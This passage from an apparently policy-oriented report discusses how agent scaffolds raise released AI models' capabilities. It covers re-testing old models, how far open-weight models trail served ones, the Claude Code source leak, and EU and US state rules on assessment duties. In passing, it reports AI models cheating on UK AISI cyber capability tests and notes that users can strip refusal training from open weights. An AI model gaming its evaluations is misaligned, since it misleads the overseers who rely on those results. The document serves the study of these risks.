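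The survey has large gaps, however. Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the servers, and people may install a tool that their agent never calls. The survey omits private tools and can't show what people use a general tool, such as a web browser, for. The method would stop working if agents wrote their own tools as they needed them. It also has to be repeated often. *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Island had examined 475,865 tools by August 2026, though this count may not be comparable with Stein's.

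Estimates of what agents are used for can differ greatly depending on the data source. In Stein's comparison, computing and mathematics make up 92% of tool downloads, 52% of Claude use through Anthropic's API, and 30% of queries to Comet, a browser agent. An assessor who looked only at downloads would conclude that hardly anyone used agents for other work.

Public leaderboards show what the best-known scaffolds achieve, but few people publish scaffolds for attacks, and developers rarely submit older models once newer ones are available. A model's score also depends on which scaffolds the organisers run. Gundlach and colleagues advise organisers to test a model in several scaffolds and take the best score if they want to know its maximum capability.

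Prizes can attract scaffolds that would not otherwise become public. In November 2024 UK AISI offered payments for new agent scaffolds to help assess dangerous capabilities, and Palisade's competitions used the same idea. People who want to keep a scaffold secret won't enter, so the winning score is a lower bound on what a private team could achieve.

Incident reports are evidence of real harm, but they arrive after the event and may not describe the scaffold. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent (Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*). New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California's public-records law doesn't cover the California reports. Outside assessors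 may therefore see only the anonymised yearly summaries that the state must start publishing by January 2027.

### A routine for testing the old model again

None of these sources measures the gain itself. For that, someone has to run the old model on the old test in a new scaffold. The chapter on forecasting described how to separate the testing shortfall from the later gain in such a test. Repeating it at fixed intervals turns it into a check on the forecast:

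1. Keep the exact weights, the tasks, the original scaffold and the logs. A maker that retires a model should keep a copy running for evaluators.
2. Every three months, for example, repeat part of the original test unchanged, to rule out causes other than the scaffold.
3. Collect new scaffolds from leaderboards, competitions and popular tools for the domain, and choose the best one on practice tasks.
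4. Run that scaffold on the original tasks with the original number of tokens, then with as many tokens as the original sum of money buys today. This separates the gain from the scaffold from the gain due to lower prices.
5. Compare the gains with the forecast, then revise the forecast and the date of the next assessment.

UK AISI already keeps old tasks for this kind of comparison. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) used 70 of AISI's 96 short cybersecurity tasks to compare new results with earlier ones. It also tested the models on all 96 tasks with 20 times as many tokens, to check that the comparison still held. But it compared different models, whereas checking for later gains requires testing the same model in different scaffolds.

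Leaks and tuning can inflate a new scaffold's score on an old test, as in the comparisons described earlier, even though a model with fixed weights can't learn the answers. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all its tests of cyber capability, so testers should check any new successes.

The routine is affordable for a company that trains advanced models. In UK AISI's tests, an attempt at the 32-step simulated network described earlier cost about $85 in tokens with Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, ten attempts in each of three new scaffolds would cost about $2,550. Preparing the scaffolds and reading the transcripts would probably cost more than the tokens.

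To see how much one result should change a forecast, suppose the forecast yearly gain was 0.4 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.4. After six months, the best public scaffold has added 0.5, with a standard error of 0.25. That is a yearly rate of 1.0, with a standard error of 0.5. The assessor can average the forecast and the measurement, giving more weight to the more precise one:

new rate = (0.4 / 0.4² + 1.0 / 0.5²) / (1 / 0.4² + 1 / 0.5²) ≈ 0.63

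If the model scored 20% at release, it now scores about 29%. At the revised rate it would reach 44% in another year, compared with 38% at the old rate. The formula assumes steady growth, so it will overstate future gains if the past gain came from one scaffold that is hard to improve.

In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the revised trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision raised expected yearly growth from a factor of 2.8 to 5.9. The trend comes from new models, so it isn't evidence about scaffolds, but it shows how much a forecast can change in three months.

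### What the model's maker can still do

If a re-test shows a dangerous gain, a company has several ways to respond when it serves the model from its own computers, but very few when the weights are public. The table builds on AISI's list of the controls that a developer loses when it publishes weights.

| Response | Maker serves the model | Weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | Can close accounts or limit risky uses to approved customers | Can't affect existing copies |
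| Add safeguards | Can monitor use and filter answers for every customer | Users can leave them out or remove them |
| Withdraw a tool | Can switch off tools it runs | Users can run their own tools |
| Withdraw the model | Can end access for everyone | Can stop only its own downloads |
| Warn defenders | Can do so while restricting the model | Can do so, but attackers keep the model |

Even a company that serves its own model has limited control over tools. It can switch off its own web search, but a customer's scaffold may connect to a different one. Stein notes that narrow tools are easier to govern than general ones. A tool that sends cryptocurrency has one clear use, while a browser can download either a harmless file or malicious software. Blocking every browser would also stop a lot of legitimate work.

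Some safeguards are part of a model's weights, but users can often undo them. UK AISI says that people with access to the weights can easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI tested this in October 2026 on public models that work with proteins and found it effective, though it may not withstand fine-tuning.

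### How far public models trail

Restricting a served model helps only for a limited time, because public models catch up. On UK AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a public model from June 2026, did about as well as the best served models from four months earlier. On the 32-step network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates that public models are 4 to 7 months behind the best served models, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

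The public models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, so a scaffold that relies on repeated attempts may be more useful with a cheap public model than with a stronger served one.

The gap could be smaller than 4 to 7 months, because UK AISI made no special effort to elicit the public models' best performance. It could also be larger for the most advanced attacks, because the measurement compares public models with served models from February 2026 and earlier, before the large advances of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Kimi K3, a newer model from China's Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks,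 according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It also helped build attacks without refusing.

If a maker restricts its model because a new scaffold has made it dangerous, attackers may be able to use the same scaffold with a public model several months later. The restriction is therefore useful only if defenders use those months to fix their systems, with the help of the best served models.

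### Why public weights need a larger allowance

In the invented example from the chapter on risk models, a scaffold that helped with all three steps of an attack raised the expected loss from $8 million to $20 million a year. If the maker serves the model and takes four months to notice the scaffold and block its use, the extra loss is $4 million. If the weights are public and attackers use the model with that scaffold for three years, the extra loss is $36 million.

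This is why the safety margin calculated earlier grew so large for public weights. The smaller margin for a served model assumes that the maker notices the scaffold and responds effectively. A company that serves a model but never retests it has the same problem as one that has published the weights, at least until something goes wrong. It should not claim the smaller margin merely because it could withdraw the model.

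Defenders of publication can answer that attackers won't use one public model for three years. UK AISI's figures suggest that better public models arrive quickly, and the old one then adds little danger. This is a good reason to shorten the period in the calculation. But if every developer assumes that someone else will soon publish a stronger model, none of them counts the harm from the whole series. A developer should use a shorter period only for harm that its own model adds, and should say so in the assessment.

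### How scaffolds spread

Scaffolds can spread even when their developers try to keep them private. On 31 March 2026 a researcher found that Anthropic had published Claude Code's source code by mistake. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the leak exposed about 500,000 lines in 1,900 files, but not the weights of any Claude model. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release.

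Copies of Claude Code's leaked source code appeared in several public collections within hours, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). *Inside Claude Code* reports that programmers had made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub by the time Anthropic removed the package. A leaked scaffold is therefore as hard to recall as published weights.

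How much a leak matters depends on whether the scaffold works well with other models. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if a scaffold and a model are fitted closely together, a thief needs both to get the full performance. If the scaffold is useful with any model, a leak can improve many models. They suggest that companies make valuable scaffolds depend on outside services that a thief can't use.

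This leak probably added little capability, because Claude Code had performed about as well on average as a much simpler public scaffold in Liu and Han's software tests. A leaked scaffold for a specialised attack could matter much more, because attackers might have nothing comparable. When a scaffold leaks, an assessor can test it on older models and public ones, using the routine above.

Security rules focus on model weights. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft (Mayer Brown, 2025). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the theft of weights as a serious incident that providers must report. Neither provision names scaffolds, so it is unclear whether a company would have to tell anyone if a powerful one were stolen.

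### When a modifier becomes the provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its main duties for a general-purpose model on the provider, normally the company that made it. Someone who modifies the model can become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission applies this only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

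The Commission uses training compute as an indication of such a change. A modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modifier would have to use more than 10²⁵. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a guide from the law firm Orrick, advises modifiers to keep a running total because several small modifications may add up.

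Building a scaffold almost certainly fails this test, because it involves no training. The Commission tells providers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, which might include a long automated search for a better scaffold, although its examples concern the production of weights. Even if such a search counted, it would normally use far less than a third of the original training compute.

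The outcome is not completely certain, because the one-third figure is only indicative and, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the guidelines are not legally binding. The Court of Justice of the EU could decide that a scaffold that transformed a model's capabilities was a significant modification. However, the FAQ says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

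For now, the model's maker remains responsible for assessing the model even after someone else builds a powerful scaffold around it. The European Commission expects makers of models with systemic risk to assess that risk throughout the model's life. According to the Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, their duties include considering the model's use in agents. The Commission can also consider tool use when deciding whether to designate a model as having systemic risk.

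Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a model's maker and order it to add safeguards or recall the model from the market. If a model's weights are public, a recall could end only the official distribution.

The Act has a separate rule for AI systems, which include the software around the model. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies one, or if it repurposes another system for a high-risk use such as screening job applicants. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) lists external tools and scaffolds among the changes that may alter a system's risk. Schnurr wrote it for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

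This rule will cover some scaffolds that the compute test misses, but probably not the ones that matter most here. The high-risk uses include recruitment, education and law enforcement, and a general scaffold for finding software flaws would usually fall outside them. The duties also start only in December 2027 or later. Schnurr also points out that the rule depends on someone choosing a high-risk purpose, but an agent with general tools might start a high-risk task that nobody deployed it for. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that the law does not formally define an agent, even though tool use increases risks that existing rules already cover in principle.

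### Later changes under American state laws

According to a California Legislature analysis, SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A scaffold built by an outsider leaves the model unchanged, so it probably doesn't require a new report. The developer's own scaffold might not either, if it ships with the same weights.

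SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they will revisit and update their safety frameworks. A developer could use this to promise re-tests with new scaffolds, but the requirement, as Mayer Brown describes it, doesn't specify such re-tests. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the state's Department of Technology will recommend revisions to the law's definitions. The department could propose that a major new tool or scaffold counts as a modification.

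New York's RAISE Act also places its duties on large developers of frontier models. Neither state gives independent scaffold developers a general duty to assess what their scaffolds add to someone else's model.

### Who should be responsible

The best reason to hold the model's maker responsible is that it can act for every user at once. It has the original test results, the usage records and a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous tasks. It can test the most important new scaffolds itself, so that thousands of small developers don't each have to learn how to test for biological or cyber risk. The maker also profits from the products that others build on its model. Without a duty to reassess, it could ignore the uses that make the model valuable.

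Makers can object that they don't control what others build and may never see it. Someone can run a private scaffold on public weights without the maker having any record of it. The downstream developer knows what the product is for, which tools it has and how customers use it, and can remove a dangerous tool without taking the model away from everyone else. Making the developer responsible would give it a reason to test before release, when changes are easiest.

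But a broad duty on downstream developers would be expensive and would miss the worst cases, because criminals won't submit their scaffolds for assessment. A hobbyist who publishes a small tool can't run a study of biological risk, and at the rate Stein measured, new tools appear too quickly for each to be fully assessed. Schnurr similarly warns that a low threshold in the EU's high-risk rules could turn many ordinary users of general-purpose systems into providers.

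The model's maker and downstream developers can divide the testing according to what each knows. The maker is better placed to re-test the model with the strongest public scaffolds, since only it can be sure of having the original weights and results. A company that sells a specialised agent for security testing or laboratory work could test how much its tools add and report large gains to the maker. This would spare small developers from testing and still cover the products most likely to surprise an assessor.

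When a model's weights are public, its maker may not know who is using it, and a downstream developer may have nobody who can act on a report. The maker then has to do more of the work before release, and outside evaluators such as UK AISI have to re-test the model afterwards. These evaluators can at least repeat a test whenever they like, because no company can change or retire their copy.
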